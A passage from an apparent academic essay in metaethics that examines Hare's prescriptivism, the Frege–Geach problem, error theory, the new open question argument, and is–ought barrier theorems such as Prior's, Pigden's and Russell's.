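A naturalist could try to avoid this conclusion by saying that "good" means "desired by me". Rønnow-Rasmussen mentions this option in reply to another of Hare's examples, in which two people agree about exactly how a wine tastes but disagree about whether it is good. It is plausible that these two are only reporting their preferences, but much less plausible that the missionary is, because the missionary and the islanders would then have nothing to argue about.

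The Gifford lecture *The Theological Frontier of Ethics* objects that Hare leaves people too free to decide what to commend. Suppose someone praises a man for running away in battle, lying to avoid discomfort and agreeing with everyone for fear of giving offence, and when asked for a reason gives only more details of the same behaviour. On Hare's theory, the speaker has unusual moral standards, but most of us would suspect that they had no moral sense at all. The lecture also concedes to Hare that, in a society where wife-beating is respectable, nobody can settle the matter by saying that a good man is by definition one who doesn't beat his wife. It seems that moral praise needs a certain kind of reason behind it, though the reason isn't part of what "good" means.

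A non-naturalist can accept nearly all of this. The missionary and the islanders share a prescriptive concept and disagree about the facts of who is good. Hare draws a different conclusion because he makes a further assumption. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Richard Mervyn Hare*, he took for granted, in the tradition of Hume, that sincerely accepting a purely factual statement involves no desire. Since he thought that sincerely accepting an "ought" does involve one, he could not count it as purely factual. Hare's examples suggest at most that moral claims are not descriptive in Tisthammer's narrow sense. He needs the assumption about desire to show that they don't state facts either.

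Hare's prescriptivism has trouble with weakness of will. A smoker says, "I really ought to stop", and lights another cigarette. If the smoker's "ought" entails a command to themselves, and accepting that command means intending to stop, the smoker can't have meant what they said. Hare first replied that such people are psychologically unable to stop, or are using "ought" in a weakened sense. Some smokers do mean only that other people think they should stop. But it seems possible for someone who can stop to believe wholeheartedly that they ought to and still carry on. Hare later acknowledged that cases of weakness of will don't all have the same explanation.

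### Moral claims inside arguments

We also use moral claims as parts of longer sentences, and this raises a problem for every theory on which such claims mainly prescribe or express attitudes. The problem is called the Frege–Geach problem. P. T. Geach raised it in the 1960s, drawing on the German logician Gottlob Frege's distinction between the content of a sentence and the act of asserting it. Geach's example is close to this one:

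1. Tormenting the cat is wrong.
2. If tormenting the cat is wrong, then getting your little brother to torment the cat is wrong.
3. So getting your little brother to torment the cat is wrong.

This argument is obviously valid. Suppose that "Tormenting the cat is wrong" means "Don't torment the cat". That may work for line 1, but someone who says line 2 isn't forbidding anything, and people who see nothing wrong with tormenting cats could accept line 2. Putting the command into line 2 also gives "If don't torment the cat, then…", which isn't grammatical.

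The prescriptivist has to explain what the words mean after "if". If they mean something different there, the argument fails in the same way as this one: "Sam is at the bank, since he is fishing from it. If Sam is at the bank, he can withdraw money. So Sam can withdraw money." If they mean the same in both lines, their meaning cannot consist in forbidding something, since line 2 forbids nothing.

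Hare replied that ordinary assertions work the same way. Someone who says "If it is raining, the match is off" hasn't asserted that it is raining. Hare thought that understanding the conditional means knowing that anyone who accepts both it and its "if" part has to accept the rest. This is true, but it only restates that the inference is good. The inference about the match is good because its premises can't both be true while its conclusion is false. A theory on which moral claims are not true or false in this way needs a different explanation for moral inferences.

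Hare hoped to develop a logic of commands. The simplest rule is that one command entails another if nobody could obey the first without obeying the second. So "Shut the door and the window" entails "Shut the door". But the rule also lets us infer "Post the letter or burn it" from "Post the letter". Hare defended this inference. He argued that "Post the letter or burn it" suggests that burning the letter would be acceptable, but that this suggestion is not part of the command's meaning, and "Post the letter" cancels it.

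Arguments that mix commands with facts need a wider rule, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on Hare shows that the obvious one goes wrong:

1. Let me get drunk.
2. Whoever gets drunk is bound to have a hangover.
3. So let me have a hangover.

If line 2 is true, line 1 cannot be satisfied without satisfying line 3. Yet someone who decides to get drunk does not thereby intend to have a hangover. The rule has to distinguish the means to a goal from its side effects. There may be a way to do this, but the simple argument about the cat did not seem to require such an elaborate rule.

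Gibbard's theory of plans explains the inference better, and without treating wrongness as a property that people describe. On this theory, to think that tormenting the cat is wrong is to rule out plans that include tormenting it. To accept "if tormenting the cat is wrong, getting your brother to do it is wrong" is to rule out plans that forbid the first but allow the second. Someone who accepts both premises and rejects the conclusion has no consistent plan left.

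Even so, negation causes difficulty, as Nicholas Unwin pointed out in 1999. Suppose that to think something wrong is simply to disapprove of it. Then:

- Jon disapproves of tormenting the cat: he thinks it wrong.
- Jon disapproves of *not* tormenting the cat: he thinks he has a duty to torment it.
- Jon does not disapprove of tormenting the cat: he may have no view about it.

None of these expresses the thought that tormenting the cat is *not wrong*. The non-cognitivist can add an attitude of tolerance to express it, but must then explain why disapproving of an act and tolerating it are inconsistent, in the way that believing something and believing its opposite are. If moral claims state facts, no such explanation is needed.

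The Frege–Geach problem gives a reason, independent of prescriptivity, to think that moral claims state facts, and non-naturalists need such a reason. But the problem has not refuted non-cognitivism, and Gibbard's work shows that non-cognitivists can say a lot in reply.

### Bloomfield on prescriptions and commands

Bloomfield (1998), in *Prescriptions Are Assertions*, argues that Hare was wrong to model prescriptions on commands. A queen who commands "Off with her head!" does not need to give a reason, and she cannot command that something be done last week. A prescription such as "You ought to apologise" is empty without reasons to support it, and it can also be about the past, as in "You ought to have apologised". People can also deny a prescription or put it after "if", which are minimal signs that a sentence is an assertion.

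Hare said only that moral claims entail commands, not that they are commands. But the past tense is a problem for this view too, because "You ought to have apologised last week" would have to entail a command about last week. Prescriptivists can reply that the sentence commits the speaker to a rule for everyone in such a situation, including people who will be in one tomorrow. This reply is not absurd, but it turns a remark about last week into an instruction about the future, when the speaker may only want you to see that you behaved badly.

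Bloomfield also offers a theory of what prescriptions assert. They have the same structure as claims about functions, such as "The function of the heart's beating is to circulate the blood". The general form is O[B(*i*), S, E, P] = C, which means that when *i* has role B in situation S and culture E, relative to purpose P, *i* ought to do C. For example, relative to the purposes that borrowing serves, a borrower in an ordinary situation ought to return what they borrowed. Including the situation allows for Plato's exception that you ought not to return a weapon to a friend who has gone temporarily mad. The prescription applies to anyone in the same position because the form also includes the role, a generality Hare had built into his theory from the start.

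Bloomfield's theory rules out non-cognitivism about prescriptions, but it is compatible with an error theory and with the view that "good" expresses an attitude. Non-naturalists will welcome the case against commands, but the theory of functions is less useful to them. Biologists can restate claims about what hearts are supposed to do in purely descriptive terms, and Bloomfield thinks normativity adds only further description and ascription. If that is right, an "ought" that ascribes a function is not a prescriptive ought in Tisthammer's sense.

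Ascribing functions probably can't explain the moral "ought", though. A torturer has a role too, and given its purposes he ought to keep his instruments in working order. To conclude that he ought to stop, we need the purposes that a person ought to have, not just those of the job. Bloomfield says that the correct moral theory ascribes these purposes. But then the theory's claims about them either contain an "ought" that the account leaves unexplained, or define a type of agent, and the torturer may say he isn't of that type.

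### Mackie and Streumer on claims that nothing makes true

Moral claims may be prescriptive assertions that are all false. J. L. Mackie defends this view in *Ethics: Inventing Right and Wrong* (1977), which begins by denying that there are objective values. He agrees with non-naturalists that ordinary moral claims assert "objective prescriptivity", the existence of requirements that direct what we do and hold whatever anyone thinks or wants. This is very close to folk moral semantics combined with moral objectivism. But he thinks that nothing in the world has this feature, so everyone who makes such a claim is in error.

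As Rønnow-Rasmussen explains, this error is about the world, not language. An account of what "God spoke to mankind" means does not establish whether God exists. Similarly, Tisthammer could be completely right about what "ought" means even if there is nothing we ought to do.

Mackie gives two main arguments against objective values. The first is that moral codes vary, and that people's ways of life explain this better than the idea that some societies perceive moral facts more clearly than others. For example, people seem to approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, not the other way round. The second, better-known argument is that objective values would be utterly unlike anything else we know of. Knowing about one would tell you what to do and make you want to do it, and we would need a special faculty to detect it. Objective values would also have to be connected somehow with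 ordinary facts. We say that an act is wrong *because* it is cruel, and Mackie asks what in the world this "because" refers to.

Non-naturalists can avoid part of this argument, since a prescriptive ought doesn't have to motivate everyone who knows it. The torturer may know that he ought to stop and not care. It would still be strange for a fact to give him a reason to stop even though stopping would serve none of his goals. Some people find this incredible, but others think it is one of the most obvious things about torture. Mackie's question about "because" is harder to answer, and supervenience raises the same difficulty for non-naturalists.

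Hare also denied that there are moral facts of the usual kind, but he wrote that belief in objective prescriptions "is not just an error". He found it hard to believe that people throughout recorded history were simply mistaken in thinking that what they meant by moral language was sometimes true. This is a fair reason to look for another interpretation before deciding that every moral claim ever made was false, though it isn't strong evidence by itself because, as Hare admits, people have been wrong about other things for just as long.

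In *Unbelievable Errors* (2017), Bart Streumer defends an error theory about all normative claims, including claims about what we have reason to believe. He accepts Jackson's conclusion that, because of supervenience, normative properties would have to be descriptive. But he thinks that normative properties could not be descriptive, and he concludes that there are no normative properties.

Given Streumer's argument, Tisthammer has to reject Jackson's principle about properties that always occur together, as Majors does, or give up either premise 4 or moral facts. So the claim that oughts are not descriptive can be a step towards denying that oughts exist.

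Streumer also holds that nobody can believe this theory. To believe it fully, we would have to believe that there is a reason to believe it, and according to the theory there are no reasons. He thinks this counts in the theory's favour because it explains why people find it so implausible. A critic can answer that if there are no reasons for belief, Streumer's arguments give us no reason to believe the theory.

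### The new open question argument

Hare and Mackie both assume that an objective moral fact would tell us what to do. Clarke-Doane argues in *Morality and Mathematics* (2020), and later in comments on Timothy Williamson's *Good as Usual* (2025), that no fact, natural or non-natural, could do this.

Williamson's book defends a realism on which moral and other normative claims often express mind-independent truths, many of which we know. As Clarke-Doane explains, Williamson thinks there are a great many properties, at least one for every normative predicate. He uses this to answer Sharon Street, who imagined communities whose evaluative words pick out different properties, with no independent standard for judging whose words are better. He replies that each community could still be expressing objective truths. Clarke-Doane agrees, but thinks the real difficulty is the question of what to do.

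Take again the case in which we ought to kill one person to save five, but *ought-twin* not to. Clarke-Doane grants by stipulation that we really ought to, in whatever sense of "ought" the realist prefers. The two sets of facts give the following answers:

| Question | In terms of "ought" | In terms of "ought-twin" |
|---|---|---|
| Should we kill the one? | We ought to | We ought-twin not to |
| Which facts should we consult? | We ought to consult facts about what we ought to do | We ought-twin to consult facts about what we ought-twin to do |
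| What would be rational? | Killing the one is rational | Not killing the one is rational-twin |

Each row restates the disagreement in the row above it, but we still have to act, and we can't both kill the one and not kill them. Clarke-Doane concludes that the question of *what to do* is still open after we have settled every fact, including the facts about what we ought to do. He thinks there is a gap here as well as the one Moore claimed between being good and having any descriptive property.

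In *Epistemic Non-Factualism and Methodology*, Clarke-Doane applies the same reasoning to belief and contrasts it with physics. Observers moving relative to one another may disagree about whether two events happened at the same time. Once physicists explain that the events are simultaneous relative to one observer but not another, no question remains about whether they are simultaneous. But if your evidence supports a claim in one sense and not in another, you still need to decide whether to believe it.

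Learning what our words mean would not settle how to treat wrongdoers either. Suppose someone opposes retributive punishment and then learns that "responsible" means, in part, "deserving retribution". They need not start to favour retribution, because they could say that we should treat people as responsible*, where being responsible* is like being responsible but doesn't involve deserving retribution.

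### What realists can say

One reply is that ordinary oughts have a special status because they are more *natural* than their twins. A property is natural in this sense, which differs from the sense in "moral naturalism", if it marks a real division in the world, as having negative charge does and being either an electron or a Tuesday does not. Clarke-Doane answers with a dilemma. If naturalness is not normative, it has no bearing on what to do. In an example Clarke-Doane borrows from Eklund, two communities have different standards for calling food "tasty". Even if one community's word picked out foods that contain a certain chemical element, and so marked a more natural property, that would be no reason to think that this community has better taste. If naturalness is normative, ought-twin will be natural-twin, and we will have to choose again, this time between natural and natural-twin.

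Realists could instead deny that properties are so plentiful, and say that there is such a thing as what we ought to do but no such thing as what we ought-twin to do. Clarke-Doane finds it awkward to believe in so few properties and still include moral ones. A non-naturalist may disagree, since moral properties could be among the basic features of reality. But Clarke-Doane adds that even without an ought-twin, we would have to decide whether to be guided by the only ought there is. The philosopher Simon Blackburn wrote that "for any fact, there is a question of what to do about it". Gibbard similarly asked why anyone should promote one non-natural property and oppose another.

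The most promising reply is that knowing what you ought to do *is* settling what to do, so there is no second question. Clarke-Doane again offers a dilemma. If it is a fact that this knowledge settles the matter, then knowledge about ought-twin settles-twin it, and we have to choose whether to settle or settle-twin it. If "settles" expresses a commitment to act, the regress stops, but then a commitment closes the question, as non-cognitivists say.

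The first half of this dilemma is weaker than it looks, because knowledge of what we ought to do may settle the question even if something else settles-twin it. In a story Lewis Carroll published in 1895, a tortoise accepts the premises of a valid argument but refuses to draw the conclusion. Achilles keeps adding a premise that if the earlier ones are true, so is the conclusion, and the tortoise accepts each one and still refuses. Whatever premises you accept, you still have to draw the conclusion yourself, but few people infer from this that there are no facts about what follows from what. Likewise, whatever facts you know, you still have to form an intention yourself, and this may be all that Clarke-Doane's argument shows.

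Clarke-Doane accepts something like this parallel and applies it to logic too. Even if classical logic exactly captures our ordinary notion of implication, we can still ask whether to reason with that notion or with another one. His position is consistent, but it means the argument isn't specifically about morality. If facts about what follows from what can exist without forcing anyone to reason well, moral facts can exist without forcing anyone to act well.

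Sarah McGrath's paper on the argument, *Starry, Starry "Right"* (2025), raises the alternative possibility that deliberation goes directly from the underlying reasons to a decision, and that moral theories explain why the things to do are the things to do. If you see a child drowning, for example, you need to know that the child is in danger and that you can help, but you don't also need to check that helping would be good. According to Bernard Williams, someone who stops to consider this has "one thought too many". If deliberation works this way, it is no objection to moral facts that they do not settle what to do.

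Clarke-Doane replies that moral theory would then be no more practical than psychology. This is a real problem for non-naturalists who believe, as Enoch does, that normative facts are for deciding what to do. It also makes the extra, non-natural fact look like one of Jackson's "ethical idlers". But non-naturalists who only want there to be a truth about whether we should help the child can accept his conclusion.

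None of this implies that anything goes. Clarke-Doane holds that we settle questions about what to do through practical reasoning, not by finding out more facts.

### Facts or decisions

Whether prescriptivity favours non-naturalism over non-cognitivism depends on what we mean by "prescriptive". Hare can accept Tisthammer's definition, on which the meaning of a prescriptive ought is not purely descriptive. He also has a simple explanation of why moral oughts fit it, since on his view they tell people to do things, which is different from describing anything. On this definition, prescriptivity counts against some kinds of naturalism but does not help decide between non-naturalism and non-cognitivism.

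If a prescriptive ought is one that settles what to do, prescriptivity favours non-cognitivism. Clarke-Doane thinks that only non-cognitivists who explain "what I ought to do" in terms of "what to do" escape the new open question argument, since to settle what to do is already to form an intention. Non-naturalists who argue that natural facts lack authority rely on something like this stronger sense of ought. Their objection that one could know every natural fact and still wonder what to do counts equally against their own view, because one could also know every non-natural fact and still wonder.

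Non-cognitivists can also explain supervenience more easily than non-naturalists can. Hare held that people who make a moral judgement about one case must make the same judgement about any case exactly like it. If Fred ought to give money to Oxfam, so ought anyone in exactly Fred's circumstances with the same beliefs and desires. This rule requires the person judging to be consistent, so it does not depend on a necessary connection between non-natural and descriptive properties.

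Non-naturalists therefore have to show on other grounds that moral claims state facts. The argument about the cat is valid for the same reason as arguments about rain. "You ought to have apologised" is about the past. People also wonder whether their firmest moral convictions are mistaken, which is different from wondering whether to change their plans. These points support non-naturalism over non-cognitivism because moral claims behave like other assertions, so one-term naturalists and error theorists can use them just as well.

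Weakness of will also counts against non-cognitivism. According to the new open question argument, realism is defective because it implies that someone can know what they ought to do and still have to decide whether to do it. Yet this seems to describe the smoker, who doesn't doubt that stopping is right but hasn't decided to stop.

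## Whether language divides into descriptive and prescriptive

Naturalists, non-cognitivists and error theorists disagree about what follows from the difference between descriptive and prescriptive claims. But some claims are hard to classify, and a critic might deny that there is a difference.

These hard cases matter more in science than in morality. A moral claim that also describes something is no problem for premise 4, because on Tisthammer's definition a fact that is partly prescriptive is not descriptive. But premise 2 requires that descriptive language can state everything scientists can, so a scientific claim that also prescribes or evaluates would be a problem for it.

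### Reports of beliefs

The simplest way to separate descriptive from prescriptive language is by vocabulary, with normative words such as "ought" and "mediocre" on one side and words such as "kill" and "electric" on the other. But "Sally believes that people ought to be kind" contains "ought" and still only describes Sally. Tisthammer therefore says that being restatable in wholly non-normative terms is sufficient for a fact to be descriptive, but not necessary.

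This protects premise 2. Psychologists study people's moral beliefs, and on a pure vocabulary test many of their findings would not be descriptive.

The case is harder if we replace "believes" with "knows". "Sally knows that people ought to be kind" can be true only if people ought to be kind, so anyone who asserts it makes a claim about what ought to be the case as well as about Sally. If psychologists study moral knowledge, premise 2 is false. Tisthammer stipulates that psychologists study only descriptive facts, which excludes this case. The stipulation seems fair here, because a psychologist can find out what Sally believes and how she came to believe it without deciding whether she is right.

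### Prior's dilemma

Some sentences join a descriptive claim to a prescriptive one. The New Zealand philosopher Arthur Prior had defended the rule that no "ought" follows from an "is", but in 1960 he gave it up because of sentences like "Tea-drinking is common in England, or all New Zealanders ought to be shot".

Suppose that this is a moral claim. Then a valid argument leads from a non-moral premise to a moral conclusion:

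1. Tea-drinking is common in England.
2. So tea-drinking is common in England, or all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

Now suppose that it isn't a moral claim. Then another valid argument has only non-moral premises, and its conclusion is plainly moral:

1. Tea-drinking is not common in England.
2. Tea-drinking is common in England, or all New Zealanders ought to be shot.
3. So all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

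Either way, an "ought" follows from an "is".

Some logicians reject the kind of inference used in the argument about shooting. In *A Farewell to Fragility*, Humberstone gives a version that avoids it and assumes only that the denial of a non-moral claim is also non-moral. If the mixed sentence is non-moral, so is its denial. That denial entails that it is not the case that all New Zealanders ought to be shot, so this second claim must be non-moral as well. But then the denial of this second claim is also non-moral, and it entails that all New Zealanders ought to be shot.

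Humberstone argues that mixed sentences can't have a category of their own, because the rule is supposed to stop us from reaching a moral conclusion from *anywhere* outside morality. Every claim therefore has to be on one side or the other.

Tisthammer doesn't need this, because none of the premises is about what follows from what. Scientists have no need to state Prior's sentence, so it doesn't threaten premise 2. However, it shows that a fact can easily count as non-natural in Tisthammer's sense. "Bismuth has more protons than silicon, or people ought to be kind" is true because bismuth has more protons, and an error theorist can accept it. If descriptive language can't express the whole sentence, the sentence states a non-natural fact. To exclude such cases, we should understand premise 4 to cover only facts that hold because of what someone ought to do, such as the fact that a particular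 act is wrong.

### Words that describe and evaluate

Calling a guard cruel for making prisoners stand in the snow for his own amusement tells us something about what he did and also seems to condemn it. Philosophers call concepts such as cruel, kind, tactful, selfish and boorish "thick", in contrast to "thin" concepts such as right and wrong (Väyrynen 2016, *Thick Ethical Concepts*).

Philosophers disagree about how thick words combine the two elements. On the separable view, "cruel" means something like "willingly causes suffering, and is bad for that reason". A psychologist could then report the suffering and leave out the judgement. On the inseparable view, we can't divide the meaning this way. John McDowell argued that people who did not share the concern behind a thick word might be unable to tell which new cases it applied to. If he is right and "cruel" belongs to the language of psychology,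 premise 2 is false.

Tisthammer could reply that evaluating is different from prescribing, and that calling the guard cruel makes no claim about what anyone ought to do. But Tisthammer also says in a note that a moral value is something people ought to value in at least some conceivable circumstance. If so, people presumably ought to oppose cruelty, and "cruel" implies an "ought".

O'Donovan (2022), in *Meta-Ethical Naturalism and the Fact/Value Dichotomy*, goes further and doubts that purely descriptive language exists. O'Donovan distinguishes a strong and a weak form of the view that descriptive and evaluative language differ in kind. The weak form, which Parfit held, accounts better for words like "cruel", and O'Donovan thinks Hilary Putnam's attack on the distinction does not undermine it. But the weak form assumes that we can make sense of description without any evaluation, and O'Donovan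 thinks nobody has yet explained what that would be.

This challenge draws on Julius Kovesi, who argued in 1967 that even everyday concepts depend on human purposes. For example, nobody could work out what counts as a table from shapes and materials without knowing what people want tables for. If no language is purely descriptive, there are no descriptive facts in Tisthammer's sense, and premise 2 is false. O'Donovan also thinks that naturalists who give up the distinction can answer Parfit's complaint that they explain normativity away.

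Kovesi's point about tables seems correct, but it does not show this much. Someone who says "There is a table in the hall" uses a concept that exists because people need somewhere to put things, but makes no claim about what anyone ought to do. The sentence is still descriptive on Tisthammer's test, which concerns what a speaker claims.

The stipulation about psychology gives a quick answer to the problem of "cruel". If psychologists study only descriptive facts, and cruelty is not wholly descriptive, then they do not study cruelty as such. But anyone who thinks psychologists do study cruelty as such will reply that Tisthammer has changed the meaning of "psychology".

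### Healthy bodies and minds

Tisthammer compares the line between descriptive and prescriptive language with the line between healthy and unhealthy people. Some people are hard to classify, but someone with a severe disease is clearly unhealthy, and someone who is fit and has nothing medically wrong is clearly healthy. Tisthammer uses "healthy" only as an example of a vague word, but the word is itself hard to classify as descriptive or prescriptive, because scientists use it and some philosophers think it is evaluative.

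Christopher Boorse, a philosopher of medicine, argued that "healthy" is a purely descriptive word. Roughly, on his account, an organism is healthy if its parts function normally for its species, sex and age. Others object that people call a condition a disease partly because it is bad for whoever has it, not only because it is unusual. Jerome Wakefield combined the two ideas by defining a mental disorder as a *harmful dysfunction*. He thought that scientists could establish whether there is a dysfunction, but that whether it is harmful depends partly on values.

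Premise 2 is safe if Boorse is right. It is probably safe on Wakefield's view too, since a psychologist could report the dysfunction separately from the harm. If nobody can separate the evaluation from the description, Tisthammer's stipulation can exclude facts about *mental* health from psychology, as it excluded facts about cruelty.

The stipulation does not help with physical health. Tisthammer stipulates that the natural sciences cover the entire physical realm, but does not define biology as the study of descriptive facts. "Jill's heart is healthy" seems to be only about the physical realm, so it states a natural fact. Premise 2 implies that this fact is descriptive, which Tisthammer has to show. A cardiologist could list how much blood Jill's heart pumps, how regularly it beats and how well its valves close. Whether this list leaves anything out depends on whether being healthy includes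 being *good* for Jill. Tisthammer allows that facts about value may be neither descriptive nor prescriptive, but premise 2 is true only if every fact that biologists can state is descriptive.

### Pigden on what logic can show

Prior's sentence is part of a long dispute about whether an "ought" can be logically derived from an "is". Many philosophers have thought the answer would show something about the nature of morality, but Charles Pigden has argued since 1989 that it shows something only about logic.

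In *Logic and the Autonomy of Ethics* (1989), Pigden points out that Prior's method can also produce conclusions containing the word "hedgehogs" from premises that don't contain it. For example, if tea-drinking is common in England, then tea-drinking is common in England or all New Zealanders are hedgehogs. The argument is valid, but nobody would say we had learned anything about hedgehogs from it.

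Pigden explains what is wrong with such cases by defining a *vacuous* expression. An expression is vacuous in the conclusion of a valid argument if we can replace it throughout the conclusion with any other expression of the same grammatical type and the argument stays valid. The test also works for another of Prior's examples:

1. Undertakers are church officers.
2. So if church officers ought to be reverent, undertakers ought to be reverent.

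We can replace "ought to be reverent" with "are hedgehogs" in both places, and the argument is just as good.

Logicians can prove that a non-logical word appears non-vacuously in the conclusion of a valid argument only if it also appears in the premises. The rule about "ought" is one case of this. Prior's conclusion about shooting all New Zealanders is not a counterexample, because "ought" is already in a premise.

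Logic in this strict sense does not depend on what non-logical words mean. It does not allow us to infer that Fritz has no wife from the premise that he is a bachelor, because that inference depends on the meaning of "bachelor". Philippa Foot argued in 1958 that an act that offends by showing disrespect must count as rude. Pigden's rule could be true even if she was right, because her argument depends on the meaning of "rude".

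Pigden, in *On the Triviality of Hume's Law*, separates three claims that philosophers often run together:

- Logical autonomy: logic alone does not take us from non-moral premises to moral conclusions.
- Semantic autonomy: moral words do not mean the same as any non-moral words.
- Ontological autonomy: moral claims are true only if there are distinctively moral facts or properties.

Only ontological autonomy conflicts with naturalism, and logical autonomy does not imply ontological autonomy. We cannot derive conclusions about hedgehogs from premises about *Erinaceus europaeus* by logic alone, yet they are the same animals. Semantic autonomy does not imply ontological autonomy either, since "water" and "H2O" differ in meaning but refer to the same substance. In 1989, Pigden thought that naturalism would probably be true if logical autonomy failed. He later gave up this view too, and concluded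 that the rule about "ought" has no bearing on whether naturalism is true.

In *Snare's Puzzle/Hume's Purpose*, Pigden reconstructs a non-cognitivist argument as an inference to the best explanation. Non-cognitivists conclude that moral claims prescribe things or express attitudes, while other claims state facts, because this best explains why we can't derive an "ought" from an "is". Pigden answers that a general rule about valid arguments already explains why we can't. The same rule stops us from deriving substantive conclusions about hedgehogs from premises that don't mention them, and claims about hedgehogs state facts.

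Pigden also uses Prior's sentence against Hare, who thought that "ought" entails a command and that no command follows from purely factual premises. On Hare's view, the sentence means something like "Tea-drinking is common in England, or shoot all New Zealanders!" and so cannot follow from the fact that tea-drinking is common in England. But it does follow, so Pigden concludes that moral claims typically do not contain a command.

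This is a strong objection to Hare, but other non-cognitivists can avoid it. On Gibbard's theory, accepting the sentence could mean ruling out the combination of believing that tea-drinking is not common and planning to spare New Zealanders. Anyone who believes that tea-drinking is common has already ruled this out, so the inference is valid.

Pigden's account depends on "ought" not being a logical word like "not" or "all". Some logicians treat it as one and accept laws such as "It is never the case that you ought to do something and also ought not to do it". On their view, such a law follows from any premises, and its "ought" is not vacuous. Pigden replies that the supposed laws are not truths of logic. In Greek tragedy, Orestes ought to kill his mother because she murdered his father, and ought not to because she is his mother. Even if no such dilemma ever arises, we can conceive of one,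 which we could not do if the law were a truth of logic.

Gerhard Schurz, who thinks "ought" is a logical word, proved a different version of the rule. He showed that if factual premises entailed "We ought to avoid power", they would also entail "We ought *not* to avoid power", so they never entail that we ought to do one thing rather than its opposite. Pigden, who thinks there are no moral facts, concedes that this version might help non-cognitivists, because it rests on special features of "ought" and so invites an explanation in terms of what moral claims are for.

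### Russell's barrier theorem

The logician Gillian Russell defends the rule differently in *Barriers to Entailment* (2023), treating it as one of five similar barriers. Two of the others are that no claim about the future follows from claims about the past, and that no claim about everything follows from claims about particular things.

Pigden (2025), reviewing the book, illustrates the barrier between particular and general claims with the Cambridge spies. "All the Cambridge spies fled to Russia" is true if we consider only Burgess and Maclean, but becomes false once we add Blunt, who stayed in Britain. "Burgess and Maclean fled to Russia" remains true however many spies we add.

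In *How to Prove Hume's Law*, Russell defines normative claims as those that a change in standards can turn from true to false. The definition uses models made up of possible worlds, one of which is the actual world. Some of the worlds are "superb", meaning that everything in them is as it ought to be. "It ought to be that A" is true if A is true in every superb world. A *shift* changes only which worlds are superb. A claim is normative if it is true in some model and some shift would make it false. Otherwise it is descriptive.

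To apply this to Prior's sentence, suppose there are three possible worlds:

- World 1: tea-drinking is common in England, and all New Zealanders are safe.
- World 2: tea-drinking is rare in England, and all New Zealanders are safe.
- World 3: tea-drinking is rare in England, and someone has shot all New Zealanders.

| Actual world | Superb world | "Tea-drinking is common" | "All New Zealanders ought to be shot" | Prior's "or" sentence |
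|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | True | True | True |
| 1 | 2 | True | False | True |
| 2 | 3 | False | True | True |
| 2 | 2 | False | False | False |

Changing which world is superb never affects whether the claim about tea is true, so that claim is descriptive. When world 2 is actual, changing the superb world from 3 to 2 makes Prior's sentence false, so that sentence is normative.

According to the theorem, descriptive premises entail a normative conclusion only if it stays true under every shift of any model in which the premises are true. To see why, suppose the premises are true in some model and a shift makes the conclusion false. The premises are descriptive, so they are still true after the shift. The shifted model therefore has true premises and a false conclusion, so the premises do not entail the conclusion.

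Prior's inference from the claim about tea falls under the "unless" clause, because if tea-drinking is common, the conclusion is true whichever worlds are superb. His argument for shooting New Zealanders is no exception to the theorem either. Its premises are both true when world 2 is actual and world 3 is superb, but a shift in which worlds are superb makes one of them false, so together the premises are normative.

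The clause also covers the principle that "ought" implies "can". If Jill cannot possibly lift a car, it follows that it is not the case that she ought to. No shift could make this conclusion false, because there is no possible world, superb or otherwise, in which she lifts it. The other barriers have similar exceptions. "I am mortal" follows from "Everyone is mortal", although claims containing "I" do not normally follow from claims without words like it.

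An earlier version of the theorem, which Russell published with Greg Restall in 2010, counted mixed sentences as neither normative nor descriptive. Peter Vranas objected that "A is necessary" counts as descriptive and "A is obligatory" as normative, yet the first entails the second. In the new version, every claim is either normative or descriptive, as Humberstone thinks the rule requires.

Pigden points out that Russell's proof gives no more support to non-cognitivism than his own proof does. No one concludes from the barrier between past and future that claims about the future are neither true nor false.

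Russell's definition helps Tisthammer in a different way, because it identifies descriptive sentences without a list of normative words. Shifting the superb worlds would not change what Sally believes, so the report of her belief is descriptive. The shift could, however, change whether she *knows* that people ought to be kind. Both results match Tisthammer's test.

However, the theorem does not show that obligations are non-natural. A naturalist may think that being obligatory just is maximising happiness, so that the amount of happiness in each world settles which worlds are superb. On this view, some of Russell's models represent impossible situations, as a model in which water isn't H2O would. The theorem is compatible with this view because it is only about logic, which permits those models.

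### Whether a blurred line defeats the argument

A blurred line between descriptive and prescriptive language is not in itself a problem for the argument. The claim that bismuth has more protons than silicon is clearly descriptive, and the claim that nobody ought to torture an infant clearly isn't, on the folk meaning of "ought". Tisthammer asks only for reasonable confidence that natural facts are on the descriptive side. But premise 2 covers everything that scientists can state, so a single scientific claim that isn't wholly descriptive would make it false.

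The argument doesn't need so strong a premise. We could restate it without dividing all language into two kinds:

1. The language of psychology and the natural sciences can state every natural fact.
2. That language makes no claims about what anyone ought to do, in the prescriptive sense.
3. No one can fully state a fact about obligation without making such a claim.
4. So no fact about obligation is natural.

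This version allows evaluative words in science, as long as they do not imply a prescriptive ought. "Healthy" probably does not, since someone who prefers drinking to a long life can agree that drinking is unhealthy and deny that they ought to stop. One-term and two-term naturalists can still reject the restated argument for the same reasons as before.

"Cruel" is a more serious problem, since it is hard to call the guard cruel and add that he did nothing wrong. To use the word against the restated argument, a critic would have to show that psychologists cannot do without it. They can already describe the guard's enjoyment, his indifference to the prisoners' pain and the effects on them. McDowell's argument gives some reason to think that we could not work out from these descriptions which other acts are cruel, but no reason to think that psychologists need to know this to explain what the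 guard did.

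## What ordinary speakers mean by "ought"

However we state the argument, it counts against moral naturalism only if ordinary people use the moral "ought" in the prescriptive sense. Tisthammer illustrates this sense with examples but cites no linguistic or experimental evidence that ordinary people use "ought" this way. Linguists and psychologists have studied "ought" for other reasons, and some of their results are relevant here.

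### A word that ranks possibilities

The standard account in linguistics comes from Angelika Kratzer, who explains "ought", "must" and "may" in terms of possible worlds. As Väyrynen (2022) describes it in *Practical Commitment in Normative Discourse*, the context of speech determines which worlds are relevant, usually those that share certain facts with the actual world (the "modal base"). It also supplies a standard for ranking those worlds (the "ordering source"). "It ought to be that p" is true if and only if p is true in all of the highest-ranked worlds.

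Suppose Mara is selling a house with hidden damp, and the buyer has not asked about it. The law where she lives forbids sellers to lie but does not require them to volunteer bad news. Three worlds matter:

- World 1: Mara tells the buyer about the damp and sells for less.
- World 2: Mara says nothing and sells at the full price.
- World 3: Mara says the house is dry, and the buyer later sues her.

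| Standard | Highest-ranked worlds | "Mara ought to tell the buyer" |
|---|---|---|
| Legal: how well she obeys the law | 1 and 2, tied | False, because she stays silent in world 2 |
| Prudential: how well she does out of the sale | 2 | False |
| Moral: how honestly and fairly she treats the buyer | 1 | True |

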